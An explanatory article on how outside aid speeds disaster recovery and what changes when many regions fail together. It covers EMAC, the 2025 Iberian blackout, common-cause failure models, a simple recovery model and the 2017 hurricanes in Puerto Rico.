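# Disaster recovery with and without help from outside: what changes when every region fails at once

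## What does help from outside do after an ordinary disaster?

Disaster recovery is the work of restoring a place after a hurricane, earthquake, flood, blackout or other sudden disaster. It starts with search and rescue, clearing roads and reconnecting power and water, and rebuilding can take years. Damaged places seldom do all of this alone. Crews drive in from the next state, the national government sends money, and relatives in undamaged towns offer spare rooms. Outside aid means the people, equipment, money, supplies and working infrastructure that reach a damaged place from places the disaster did not hit. Mutual aid is outside aid under a standing agreement in which each member promises to help the others.

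Outside help depends on some nearby region still being in working order. This is usually the case, because most disasters, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, damage one region and leave the rest of the country intact. A few kinds of event could affect many regions at once. The COVID-19 pandemic reached every American state within weeks, a severe solar storm could damage power grids on several continents, and a fault in widely used software or AI systems could stop work in many places at the same time. How much would be lost in such an event depends on what outside aid does when it is available.

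### Crews, staff, money and a working neighbour

Repair crews are the most visible form of it. Every place has a certain repair capacity, the rate at which it can put damage right with the people, parts and tools at hand, and no place keeps enough of these on the payroll for its worst storm. Suppose that a power company with 200 line crews faces 10,000 crew-days of work. Alone it needs fifty days; with 800 borrowed crews it needs ten. (The figures are invented, and real crews also wait for transformers and for somebody to clear the road.)

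American electric utilities therefore belong to regional mutual-assistance groups. A company in a storm's path asks the others for line crews, usually before landfall. The lenders release the crews they can spare once the forecast shows that the storm will miss them, and the host company directs the work and pays for it. Restoring power can be slow. Hurricane Hugo in 1989 left more than a million residents without electricity for two to three weeks, according to *The Emergency Management Assistance Compact* (2014), a history by the National Emergency Management Association. States lend heavy labour in a similar way. After Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, North Carolina sent a train loaded with equipment and flew 300 people to Homestead to clear debris for three weeks.

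Disaster areas also run short of workers other than power-line crews. Pew Charitable Trusts' *In Natural Disasters, States Lend Each Other a Hand* (2017) reports that 135 specialists travelled to South Carolina after Hurricane Matthew in 2016, some from as far away as Washington and Alaska, at a cost of $3.4 million. Across the states that Matthew hit, the visitors included nurses, search teams and experts in federal disaster aid paperwork. The paperwork experts matter because a county that fills in the forms badly may wait a long time for its money.

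Outside help usually provides money and refuge together. In the 1985 earthquake, Mexico City lost less than two percent of its housing, and people who had to leave their homes moved in with friends and relatives elsewhere in the metropolitan area. Hurricane Katrina flooded 80 percent of New Orleans in August 2005. Both figures come from *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay by the disaster sociologist E. L. Quarantelli for the Social Science Research Council. People who fled New Orleans could not find refuge elsewhere in the city, so they had to find beds, schools and hospitals in other cities, above all Houston. With its businesses shut, the flooded city could not pay for its own repair, and the money had to come from taxpayers elsewhere. Other states also supplied at least $800 million in personnel and equipment to the Gulf region after Katrina and the later hurricanes Rita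 and Wilma, according to Pew.

Sometimes a neighbour can help just because its own system still runs. Most power stations need electricity to run their pumps and controls before they can start. After a total blackout, grid operators must either use the few plants that can start unaided, called black-start plants, or draw power from a grid that is still live. The operators of mainland Spain and Portugal faced this problem on 28 April 2025, when both grids collapsed at 12:33 pm and more than 50 million people lost power.

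Eleven minutes later, at 12:44, operators re-energised a first high-voltage line between France and Spain. The link with Morocco followed at 13:04, while several Spanish hydroelectric plants were starting without power from the grid. These times come from the preliminary chronology of ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that the French link restored the first substation, at Hernani near the border, at 12:43.

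Portugal's grid connects only with Spain's, which was also dark, so the Portuguese operators had to begin with their own plants. Their first attempts failed, and they had no working plant until 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the collapse. A second started at 17:26, and at 18:36 a line from the recovering Spanish grid was connected, which sped up the work. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) summarises the official panel's findings that Spain began its restart with help from its neighbours and added its own plants, while Portugal began alone and had help later.

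Even so, Portugal finished first, restoring its whole transmission grid by 00:22, while Spain needed until about 04:00. Spain's grid is much larger, so comparing the two times gives little evidence of how many hours the French and Moroccan links saved. Better evidence on the value of outside help comes from within Spain. Local restarts failed in several regions, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to restore power there from neighbouring zones, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), an account of the panel's final report. A plant that is supposed to start by itself may well fail to do so when it is needed.

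Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling cross-border capacity would not have sped up the recovery, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* (2025). A restart needs a modest amount of power at the right moment, so a second cable to France adds little if the first one works. His point is about the size of the links. It does not show that Spain would have recovered as fast without a neighbouring grid still running, which nobody has tested.

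Help from abroad also included expertise. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel that investigated the blackout had 49 members, and its two chairs came from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary.

### How American states came to lend each other staff

Until the 1990s, American states largely improvised the help they gave each other, and any agreements they had each set their own terms. Then Hurricane Andrew hit Florida on 24 August 1992 and left nearly 200,000 people homeless. Most of the federal aid took six days to arrive. Kate Hale, who ran emergency management in Dade County, asked, "Where in the hell is the cavalry on this one?" Florida's governor, Lawton Chiles, appealed directly to other governors. They sent help, but the states had no settled procedure for sending people across state lines or protecting them legally once they arrived.

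A few weeks later he proposed a standing agreement to the Southern Governors' Association, and its 19 members signed one in August 1993. It was only one or two pages long, and lawyers found gaps in it. The most serious was that a state whose own law shielded its employees from lawsuits could be sued in a state with weaker protection, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1979 that a state's immunity stops at its border. The lawyers fixed this by making the state that receives help responsible for liability. They also advised that each state legislature pass the compact and that Congress approve it.

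The governors renamed the agreement the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) and opened membership to every state. The National Emergency Management Association dates the opening to January 1995, while EMAC's own timeline puts it a year earlier. When Hurricane Opal struck in October 1995, Florida had not yet passed the compact, so Mississippi's lawyers insisted on a special short-term agreement before they would let helicopters go. Florida joined the following year. Congress consented to the compact in October 1996, which made it federal law. All 50 states, the District of Columbia and four territories now belong.

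The procedure has five steps. Suppose that a hurricane strikes Louisiana.

1. **Declaration.** The governor declares an emergency, because the compact applies only under a governor's declaration.
2. **Request.** The state's emergency management agency asks the other members for what it lacks, say forty nurses and two search teams. A small advance team from other states may help it to find lenders.
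3. **Offer.** States with people to spare reply with what they can send and what it will cost. Many have written up such packages of staff and equipment beforehand. Once lender and borrower agree on conditions, the terms bind both in law.
4. **Deployment.** The nurses travel under the authority of their own state's agency, and EMAC's *30+ Years of Service* explains that their licences hold across the state line.
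5. **Repayment.** The lender documents its costs and Louisiana pays them, whether or not Washington declares a federal disaster. If it does, the federal government generally covers 75 percent. According to Pew, payment can take a few weeks or several months.

The first deployment after EMAC opened to all states was 25 people from Mississippi, sent for Hurricane Opal. In 2005, EMAC deployed 67,000 people over 215 days for hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma, in what it calls the largest mutual-aid deployment in the country's history. About 53 percent of the personnel in the first two weeks of that response came through the compact. Search teams from 16 states rescued 6,582 people, and health workers from 28 states treated more than 160,000 patients. These numbers don't show how many of the rescued would have reached safety some other way, but interstate help on this scale seems to have been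 more than a supplement.

Deployments have been smaller in more recent years. Between 2016 and 2019, states deployed more than 29,000 people through EMAC, according to *COVID-19 pandemic strained usual interstate resource sharing during emergencies* (2020), from the Council of State Governments (CSG) Midwest. More than half the states requested help in those years, and all but one sent it. The three big hurricanes of 2017 account for 16,556 of those deployments, so demand was concentrated in one year, and most of the help came from states the storms had missed. Hurricanes Helene and Milton drew 6,287 people in 2024, and the Texas floods of July 2026 drew 573.

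### Emergencies, disasters and catastrophes

The fifty states can help one another after a disaster such as a flood in Texas. Quarantelli, who founded the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, spent decades studying whether the same arrangement would work for something much bigger. He held that events differ in kind as they grow, and sorted them into three classes.

An emergency is a house fire or a traffic accident, which the usual services handle in the usual way. In a disaster, organisations that have never met must work together (348 of them turned up at one Canadian factory fire), they lose some of their freedom to act, they work to different standards, and the line between public and private property blurs. Medical staff give each patient less care than usual, for instance, and spend time on spreading the injured more evenly among hospitals, while officials commandeer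 private trucks. The community itself, however, still mostly stands. A catastrophe differs from a disaster in six ways:

1. The event damages most or all of the community's buildings, including the bases of the emergency services.
2. Local officials cannot do their usual jobs, often well into the recovery.
3. Nearby communities cannot help.
4. Most everyday functions, such as work, schooling, power, water and telephones, stop together.
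5. National media cover the event far more heavily and for longer, with less checking of rumours.
6. National politicians become directly involved, and a symbolic visit is no longer enough.

The third of these bears most directly on outside aid. Catastrophes tend to be regional, Quarantelli wrote, so they strike a town and its neighbours together. He gave typhoons in the Philippines and the area around Chernobyl as examples. Help converges on one target after a disaster, but after a catastrophe the neighbours have nothing to contribute and compete for whatever arrives from further off, which the stricken places then share unequally. The small cities of southern Mississippi that Katrina devastated could otherwise have expected help from New Orleans, the big city of the area, but they got none because it was under water.

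Quarantelli gave this point less weight in his earlier work. *Disasters and Catastrophes* (Quarantelli, 1993) listed only four differences and mentioned the stricken neighbours in a remark under the first. The later SSRC essay gave them their own heading. He offered the list as a sketch, and it doesn't specify how many neighbours must be down before a disaster becomes a catastrophe.

Katrina, his textbook case, also drew 67,000 people through EMAC. Help was no longer available nearby, so the stricken towns got it from further away, with more delay and, he expected, more friction between locals and strangers. Even in the American examples of his worst class of event, then, the rest of the country was intact.

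### What mutual aid takes for granted

Whether helpers survive depends on how failures are connected, and engineers distinguish several kinds of connection. Correlated failures happen together more often than they would by chance. For example, frost makes every car battery on a street more likely to fail, so several die on the same morning, although on most mornings none do. A common-mode failure is a correlated failure in which a single shared cause disables several things directly, as when a power cut stops every mains-powered clock in a house. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, a lorry breaks down at a junction, the queue behind it blocks the previous junction, and the blockage spreads until half the town is stuck.

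The Iberian blackout was a cascade. Generators in southern Spain had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each one that disconnected let the voltage rise further and trip the next generator's protection. A hurricane is closer to a common-mode failure, because one storm directly knocks out the power lines, the hospital and the fire station, though only in the places it passes through.

Mutual-aid agreements, like insurance, depend on their members not all needing help at once. If ten states each had a one-in-ten chance of being in trouble in a given week, and their troubles were independent, all ten would be in trouble together in one week out of ten billion. But if a single event that strikes all ten also occurred once in a thousand weeks, they would be in trouble together about that often. Adding members would not reduce that frequency if the event struck them too.

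Article IV of the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) allows a state to withhold whatever it needs for its own reasonable protection, so states agreed to lend only what they could spare. The clause hardly mattered for most of the compact's history, because most states had something to spare. In 2020, when all 50 states were under a declaration of emergency at the same time, the director of the association that runs EMAC said that a state's medical resources had to be "kept close to home".

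## How much slower is recovery without outside help?

No one can observe the same disaster both with and without outside help, so a simple model of rebuilding is the place to start. In the model, a region that has lost nine-tenths of its economy gets back to 90 percent of its former size in about 44 weeks on its own and about 14 weeks with generous outside aid. If most repairs need several industries to be running at once, recovery takes about 133 weeks alone and 16 with help. The parameters are invented, as in the other worked examples here, so the numbers illustrate how the delay arises and don't predict how long any real recovery would take.

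Outside help speeds recovery in two ways. Regions that can borrow from each other have more spare crews and parts than any of them could maintain alone. After a disaster, the borrowed people also do work that the damaged region can no longer do itself.

### Sharing a reserve of crews

Suppose each of ten regions needs 100 repair crews in an average season, with a standard deviation of 30. A cautious region might keep 60 spare crews, enough for a season two standard deviations worse than average. If the regions never lent crews to each other, they would hold 600 spare crews in total.

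If they do lend, they only have to cover the variation in their total need. That variation depends on whether one region's bad season falls in another's quiet one. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, follows a rule that Kellogg's *Random variability*, a set of teaching notes, gives for two quantities: the variance of the sum is the two variances added together, plus twice their covariance. For n regions, each with standard deviation s, and a correlation of c between every pair, the total variance is ns² + n(n − 1)cs². A correlation of 0 means that the needs are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall in lockstep. Taking the square root and dividing by n gives the reserve per region, which is proportional to

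s × √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

For the ten regions, this works out as follows.

| Correlation between regions' needs | Reserve, compared with going it alone | Spare crews held by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 190 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 262 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 445 |
| 1 | 100% | 600 |

At a correlation of 1, the agreement to lend crews saves nothing, because every region needs its own crews in the same week. Adding more regions doesn't help much either. As the number of regions n grows, the reserve per region falls only as far as s√c, where c is the correlation. With a correlation of just 0.1, a pool of a thousand regions does about as well as ten regions whose needs are unrelated.

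The formula comes from the theory of inventory pooling, which covers how much stock a firm needs to supply many shops from one warehouse. Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, showed that when the shops' demands are alike and uncorrelated, the cost of holding too much or too little stock grows only with the square root of the number of shops. The saving from sharing a warehouse shrinks as the shops' demands become more correlated.

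Eppen assumed that demand follows the normal, bell-shaped curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Bimpikis and Markakis, in *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, instead used curves in which extremes are much more common. Pooling n independent demands then cuts the reserve by a factor of n^((α − 1)/α), where α is a number between 1 and 2 that falls as extremes become more common. At α = 2, the normal case, pooling ten locations cuts the reserve by a factor of 3.2. At α = 1.2, roughly the value other researchers found for book sales at Amazon, the factor is only 1.5, so the pooled reserve is still 68 percent of what the ten locations would hold separately.

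Disaster needs probably don't follow a normal curve, but are skewed so that a few very large disasters account for much of the total. The three big hurricanes of 2017, for instance, dominated several years of EMAC deployments. The 32 percent in the table is therefore probably optimistic, even for regions whose disasters are unrelated.

### Villages that share their harvests

Economists ask a similar question about households. An individual shock, such as a sick ox or a failed field, hits one family and leaves the neighbours able to help, while a shared shock, such as a failed monsoon, leaves the whole village short. Townsend (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, tested how well people in three poor farming villages in southern India insured each other against both kinds of shock. He used records of 40 households in each village from 1975 to 1984.

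In theory, villagers who insured each other perfectly would eat as if they had pooled all their grain and divided it up. Each family's consumption would depend on the village total, and its own harvest would matter only through what it added to that total. Townsend found something close to this, with household consumption moving with the village average. After he allowed for that average, a family whose income fell by 100 rupees typically cut its consumption by about 5 rupees, and by no more than 14 in any of his main estimates for total income and crop profits. Badly measured incomes could also produce such small numbers, but he tested for this and found few signs of it.

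Statistical tests rejected the strict theory of perfect insurance, and landless labourers were less insured than farmers. In Aurepalle, one of the three villages, a landless family cut its consumption by about 36 rupees for every 100 it lost, while a farming family cut its consumption by about 4.

Neighbours could help each other because their incomes didn't move together much. They grew different crops on different soils, and in Aurepalle rain seemed to fall unevenly even between plots. Profits from castor, a cash crop, had a correlation of only 0.37 between two of that village's soils. Gifts, loans and bullock sales within the village can move food or money from a lucky family to an unlucky one, but they don't increase the village's total. Stored grain can add to what the village has in a bad year by carrying food over from a good one. Otherwise, a village in a drought needs help from a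 place where it rained. Townsend interpreted the remaining swings in a village's average consumption as risk that the wider region had failed to remove.

### Why a third generator adds so little

A correlation describes needs that rise and fall together to some degree all the time. Engineers often face a different pattern, in which duplicate machines usually fail separately but occasionally all fail together. They call the joint failures common-cause failures and usually account for them with the beta-factor model. K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

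In the model, a fraction β of a machine's failures come from a common cause that disables every copy at once. If the machine's failure rate is λ, common-cause failures occur at rate βλ, and failures that affect only that machine occur at rate (1 − β)λ.

Suppose a hospital has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures were independent, both would fail together one time in 10,000. Now suppose that beta, the share of each generator's failures that come from a common cause, is 5 percent, perhaps because fuel in a shared tank sometimes goes bad. The common cause alone stops both generators 5 times in 10,000, and separate failures coincide another 0.9 times. The hospital loses both generators about once in 1,700 attempts, roughly six times as often as if the failures were independent.

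If failures were independent, a third generator would bring the risk down to one in a million. With a beta of 5 percent, it brings the risk down to about one in 2,000, and more generators of the same kind can't bring it below that because they all draw on the same tank.

Engineers have to estimate beta, partly by guesswork. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of equipment and staff training. The answers give a beta of 0.5 to 5 percent for the units that process signals, and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for the devices, such as valves, that carry out the shutdown. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem a bit arbitrary. The model also assumes that a common cause disables every copy, which is too pessimistic for large groups because a real shock may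 spare some copies.

A common-cause failure needs a root cause, such as the bad fuel, and a coupling factor, which is something the machines share that exposes them all to that cause. Rausand and Lundteigen's examples of coupling factors include a shared design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. Buying a better generator reduces the root causes, while giving the second generator its own tank or choosing a different make removes a coupling factor.

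Regions that lend to each other serve as each other's backup. If ten states are each in trouble one week in ten, and an event that strikes them all comes once in a thousand weeks, then beta, the share of each state's trouble that comes from a shared cause, is 1 percent. Distance between the regions keeps the same weather from hitting them all, but it doesn't help if they all depend on the same supplier.

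### Rebuilding with and without help

Smaller reserves explain why a region may run short of crews, but not how long it then takes to rebuild. For this, let F be the share of the region's economy that is working, from 0 to 1, and let it grow according to

dF/dt = (rF + a)(1 − F)

The left side is the speed of recovery, and rF on the right is the home repair capacity. This capacity rises with F because the people, lorries, fuel and electricity needed for repairs are part of the economy. Outside aid, a, arrives at a steady rate however bad things are. The factor (1 − F) slows recovery as less remains to be repaired. Marketing researchers use the same equation for the spread of a new product, with advertising in place of outside aid and word of mouth in place of home repair.

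If r is 0.1 a week and a tenth of the economy is working at the start, a region without aid repairs less than one percent of its economy in the first week. If a is also 0.1, it repairs almost ten percent. That value of a is generous, since it means that helpers can do as much repair as the region could do for itself if it were undamaged.

The time that the region needs to get from a starting level F₀ to a later level F₁ is

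1/(r + a) × ln[(rF₁ + a)(1 − F₀) / ((rF₀ + a)(1 − F₁))]

By this calculation, recovery from 10 percent to 90 percent takes about 44 weeks without aid and 14 with it. Starting from 1 percent, it takes about 68 weeks without aid and 15 with it. The deeper damage adds only one week for the region with helpers, because they replace the lost nine percent almost at once. The region on its own needs 24 more weeks because it has to grow its repair capacity from almost nothing, and at this rate the working share doubles only about every seven weeks. Portugal's grid operators had a similarly slow start after the 2025 blackout.

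Even a small amount of aid makes a difference when little is left. With a tenth as much help (a = 0.01), recovery from 1 percent takes about 41 weeks, 27 fewer than with no help. The other nine-tenths of the aid save only about another 26 weeks. For a region that starts at 10 percent, the same small flow of help cuts the time from 44 weeks to 35.

### When repairs need several industries at once

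The model so far treats the economy as one thing, but a line crew needs diesel for its truck, a telephone to get instructions, and a road. Suppose that each repair needs two industries and that each of them is a tenth intact. If the surviving parts are scattered at random, only one repair site in a hundred has both. To represent this, replace rF with rF²:

dF/dt = (rF² + a)(1 − F)

The table shows how many weeks a region needs to reach 90 percent, with r = 0.1 throughout and a = 0.1 where there is aid.

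| Share of the economy still working at the start | One industry, no aid | One industry, with aid | Linked industries, no aid | Linked industries, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | 9 | 31 | 10 |
| 10% | 44 | 14 | 133 | 16 |
| 1% | 68 | 15 | 1,057 | 17 |

The links between industries slow recovery a lot when the damage is deep and no aid comes, but they hardly matter with aid, because the helpers bring their own diesel and radios. A region that keeps half of its economy takes about three times as long to recover alone as it does with help, and one that keeps a tenth takes about eight times as long. In the last row of the table, a region takes twenty years to recover. That figure isn't a literal forecast, because it assumes people wait passively for everything they lack.

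### What the model leaves out

People find substitutes for what they lack, such as running pumps off tractors and keeping records on paper. Officials can also reserve the remaining diesel for line crews, so the surviving diesel and trucks end up in the same places, which undoes much of the squaring. Real recoveries without aid should therefore fall somewhere between the two versions of the model, probably nearer to the first where the authorities still function.

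Some repairs depend on scarce parts, so extra crews make little difference. For example, factories produce only a limited number of large power transformers each year. The outside help that matters for these repairs is a working factory elsewhere.

The model also leaves out decay, although food spoils, unpaid workers leave, and unmaintained machines break down. If one percent of whatever still works fails every week, recovery in the single-industry version is slower and stops just short of 90 percent. With the same decay in the version with linked industries, a region without aid recovers only if more than about 11 percent of its economy survived, and from 10 percent it declines. A very small flow of aid (about 0.0003 a week, with the same parameters) removes this threshold, though recovery would then be extremely slow. Of all the omissions, this one most strengthens the case that some outside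 help differs in kind from none.

Learning reduces the slowdown, because crews get faster with practice, and crews that rebuild for two years have more time to improve than crews that finish in four months.

Governments could speed recovery by requisitioning equipment and quickly deciding which district comes first, or slow it by spending weeks arguing about the order. Aid can also be delayed, as it was after Hurricane Andrew, but in the model it all arrives on the first day.

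### The rescue effect in ecology

In both versions of the model, a region with nothing left and no aid stays at zero forever. Similarly, a patch of habitat whose animals have died out stays empty until more arrive from elsewhere. Immigrants can also prevent extinction by adding to a small population before it disappears. Brown and Kodric-Brown proposed this mechanism, called the rescue effect, almost fifty years ago, according to *Empirical Evidence for the Rescue Effect from a Natural Microcosm*.

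Rescue works only if some populations are doing well while others crash. Populations that rise and fall together over long distances are generally more prone to extinction, according to *Population Fluctuations and Synchrony of Grassland Butterflies in Relation to Species Traits*, because several can die out at once with no immigrants to save them. Shared weather, disease and predators can all cause populations to rise and fall together.

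The reason populations rise and fall together also matters. *Metapopulation dynamics in a changing climate* deals with a butterfly that lives in scattered patches of habitat, where increasingly similar weather has brought the local populations into step. The paper notes that migration can also do this, but migrating butterflies resettle empty patches. Synchrony caused by weather is likely to do more harm because it brings no butterflies to resettle those patches.

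Migration can also endanger a species, as Fox and colleagues found in an experiment with microscopic predators and their prey. When the animals moved freely between habitats, their cycles of boom and crash synchronized and the predators died out everywhere. When the experimenters repeatedly wiped out the predators in one habitat or another, the species as a whole survived, because the local extinctions kept the cycles out of sync. *The three regimes of spatial recovery*, which describes the experiment, adds that this fails if movement is very strong, because the habitats synchronize again almost at once, and local extinctions frequent enough to prevent this would themselves kill off the species.

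Connections between power grids have the same two effects, since Portugal's grid went down with Spain's and later got help from it.

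## What happens when the helpers are partly hit as well?

The rebuilding model mostly covered two cases, a region that gets generous outside aid and one that gets none. Overlapping disasters fall somewhere in between. A second hurricane may arrive while crews are still busy with the first, or a heatwave may also hit the neighbours who would otherwise sell their spare electricity.

In recent overlapping disasters in the United States, staff became gradually scarcer as more places needed them, and improvised help filled much of the gap. Fixed reserves, such as stored drinking water or spare power plants, hid the shortage until they ran out, and then people suddenly went without. It is harder to tell how much the overlap delayed recovery, because the worst delay, in Puerto Rico, had several other causes.

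### Three hurricanes in 26 days

Hurricane Harvey hit Texas on 25 August 2017. Irma passed just north of the US Virgin Islands and Puerto Rico on 6 September and reached Florida four days later. Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September, and severe wildfires followed in California. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal disaster aid, had to deal with all of this on top of 692 earlier disasters that were still open. FEMA (2018) describes how it coped in an after-action report.

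In 2015 FEMA's planners estimated that the agency needed 16,305 disaster staff, enough for nine disasters at once, two of them of the largest class. One disaster of that class would take 6,630 people. In August 2017 the agency had 10,683, or 86 percent of its target for the year, and nearly 30 percent of its workforce was away on smaller disasters. That left roughly 7,500 people. By the 2015 estimate, they could cover one very large disaster and about an eighth of a second, and 2017 brought five. The estimate of 6,630 was probably too high, though, since none of the hurricanes ever had that many FEMA staff working on it.

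The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018) that at the height of the deployments in October 2017, 54 percent of deployed FEMA staff were in roles for which they were not rated as qualified. FEMA rates staff as qualified for a role once they have the training and experience for it.

The overlap doesn't explain all of that. Two days after Harvey's landfall, before the other storms arrived, only 56 percent of FEMA's disaster workforce were certified for their jobs, against a target of 80 percent. The two figures don't cover quite the same people, but they suggest that the overlap made an existing shortage somewhat worse. Certificates are also an imperfect guide to competence. Interviews in the field found many uncertified staff who did the work well, along with some whom FEMA had promoted beyond their abilities.

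The shortage was much more abrupt among specialists. FEMA had 16 incident management teams, the senior staff who go in first and run the federal side of a response. On the day Maria hit Puerto Rico, twelve were in areas hit by the hurricanes and four were at other disasters, so none was free. Three days later, only 2 of 36 emergency communications units were still available, while 95 percent of Puerto Rico's mobile phone towers were out of service. FEMA moved teams from one disaster to another and put together new ones from whoever it could find.

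When Maria hit, 81 percent of the staff who knew FEMA's supply-tracking system were in Texas or Florida. Containers often reached Puerto Rico with no label except "disaster supplies", so workers had to open them to learn what was inside.

Stocks ran down in the same way. FEMA kept a warehouse in Puerto Rico for both Caribbean territories and sent out more than 80 percent of its stock of selected goods after Irma. Maria arrived before the replacements, which took six or seven days by barge, plus loading and unloading. The plans assumed that at least one territory's supply base would survive a hurricane and could serve the other, but Irma and Maria damaged the bases in both. A mutual-aid pool of two territories is very small, and the same storms can hit both.

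Generators were scarce too. FEMA had 695 in stock when Maria struck, including 73 on the island. By the end of November, facilities in Puerto Rico had requested about 1,400, and the Army Corps of Engineers had installed 693. FEMA judged that only several hundred of the facilities needed one, but it still could not supply every site on its priority list.

The rest of the country also depended on Puerto Rico for medicines made in its factories. FEMA had to help ship drugs off the stricken island, which nobody had planned for.

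### Where the extra help came from

Even so, the federal government found many substitutes. FEMA borrowed 4,063 people from other civilian agencies, more than three times as many as after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and hired 4,095 local residents. It increased the number of people answering survivors' calls from 590 to a peak of 7,377. The Defense Department sent nearly 14,000 staff. Four states lent 30 experienced managers directly to FEMA, and a participant from Utah said that "now this time FEMA needed the states".

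These substitutes were good at work that takes little training, and less good at replacing specialists. Some were also taken from recovery work elsewhere. FEMA closed nine field offices early, where 298 people had been working on older disasters, and sent 242 of them to the hurricanes within 90 days. None of the offices reopened. Regional offices took over the work, and the after-action report gives no measure of whether the older recoveries slowed down.

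Harvey and Irma also used up FEMA's standing contracts for meals, tarpaulins and water, so it had to find new suppliers quickly for Maria. It signed 1,464 contract actions in about three months and cancelled only three contracts. It also issued 515 priority orders, which oblige a supplier to serve the government before its other customers, compared with one each after Katrina and Sandy. These orders don't increase the total supply unless factories can produce faster.

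All of this worked because the rest of the economy was running. The borrowed civil servants came from offices that could spare them, and the new suppliers had goods to sell.

### Why Puerto Rico waited eleven months for electricity

Power came back quickly on the mainland. About ten days after landfall, 55,000 customers in Texas were still without it, down from a peak of roughly 300,000. In Florida, more than six million customers lost power, and 75,000 were still without it ten days later. That left about 18 percent of the outages in Texas and about 1 percent in Florida, although Florida needed help second. The comparison is imperfect because floodwater kept crews out of parts of Texas, but it suggests that one earlier hurricane did little to slow the next repair job where crews could drive to it.

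In Puerto Rico, by contrast, 5.4 percent of customers had power again by 3 October, 13 days after Maria, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Utility estimates in GAO's *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019) show that reconnecting everyone whose building could safely take electricity took about 11 months there and about 5 months in the US Virgin Islands. The report calls the blackout the longest in American history. Maria was the third big storm of the season, but at least four other factors could also help explain the slow recovery.

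Scarcity of materials was the clearest effect of the overlap. Utilities in Texas, Florida and the islands were all buying poles, wire and transformers at once. Stocks were low, and some items became available only as factories made them. The Virgin Islands already had supply problems, which got worse once repairs began in Puerto Rico. Quarantelli expected stricken neighbours to compete for whatever arrived from further away, and here they did. But some of the delay would have happened anyway, because Puerto Rico had almost no local stockpile and used some equipment that isn't standard on the mainland.

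The overlap also hurt the island directly. Irma had left 70 percent of the island's electricity customers without power two weeks earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico*.

Crews and trucks had to come by sea or air. The port of San Juan reopened after three days, but only in daylight, and ports and airports ran below capacity for about a week after landfall. Shipping remained slower than driving, but distance alone seems to explain a delay of weeks rather than months.

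The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA) owed about $9 billion before Hurricanes Irma and Maria and had put off maintenance for years. It had also cancelled its tree-trimming programme, which FEMA officials told GAO contributed to the destruction of the power lines. Maria would have severely damaged a well-kept grid too, so nobody can say how much of the eleven months it took to restore power was due to neglect.

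**Late and poor decisions.** Mainland utilities were ready to help. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, the association of investor-owned power companies, said of the industry's offer of crews and materials, "It was never requested" (Behr, 2017, *Puerto Rico's missing cry for help*). One of the first repair teams from the mainland, 41 people from Jacksonville, Florida, started work on 10 and 11 October, three weeks after the storm.

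PREPA's chief executive, Ricardo Ramos, told Behr that his utility could not afford the financial guarantees that mainland companies wanted in advance. It hired Whitefish Energy, a two-year-old company from Montana, which did not ask for a guarantee. PREPA did not formally ask the industry for mutual aid until 31 October, 41 days after landfall. The guarantees explain only the first days of that delay, because on 26 September the federal government promised to pay the full cost of recovery assistance for 180 days. Broken telephones explain some of the delay, but the National Guard had a working satellite link near San Juan three days after the storm, and Ramos gave an interview to CNN within days.

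Federal agencies lost time too. On 30 September, FEMA asked the Army Corps to lead the repairs. The Corps had never done this job in a domestic disaster and had no contract ready for it. A rival bidder's protest then delayed one of the contracts it signed.

After PREPA's request, two industry experts arrived on 3 November, management teams followed in December, and the industry sent more crews in January. About 58 percent of customers who could safely receive power had it on 3 January, and 95 percent did by the end of March. If the steps after the request had taken just as long but started on the day of landfall, PREPA would have gained six weeks, and perhaps more if the early crews had found the storm damage easier to sort out.

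The Virgin Islands are roughly comparable to Puerto Rico. The same two storms hit them, they are just as far from the mainland, and their utility was also insolvent, with too many lines and heavy transformers on old poles. The hurricanes damaged more than 90 percent of its overhead lines. The utility hired contractors and received mutual aid, the federal government sent a 36-person power crew, and restoring power took five months. PREPA took six months longer, but it has 1.5 million customers and the Virgin Islands utility has about 55,000, so the difference reflects the size of the job as well as the decisions made.

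Mainland line crews were available and waiting, so a shortage of helpers cannot explain the slow start. The overlapping disasters probably delayed Puerto Rico's recovery by some weeks or a few months, because materials, generators and federal staff were scarce, but nobody has measured the delay.

### Neighbours with the same weather

Power grids show more clearly what happens when helpers run short, because operators record every megawatt and the effect appears within minutes. Supply has to match demand at every moment. A utility that is short of power can import it, and planners count on these imports when they decide how many plants to keep.

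The federal energy regulator's *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (FERC, 2020) reports that California's planners expected a peak demand of 44.7 gigawatts in August 2020 and lined up 51.4 gigawatts, a 15 percent margin. On 14 August demand reached 46.8 gigawatts while 5.4 gigawatts of generating capacity was out of order, so the state needed 52.2. The next day it needed 51.5.

Based on planned supply, California was short of power by less than 2 percent on the first day and by almost nothing on the second. The actual shortfall was larger because most types of power source also delivered less than planned. Hundreds of thousands of customers lost power for about an hour on those two evenings, in the state's first rolling blackouts since 2001.

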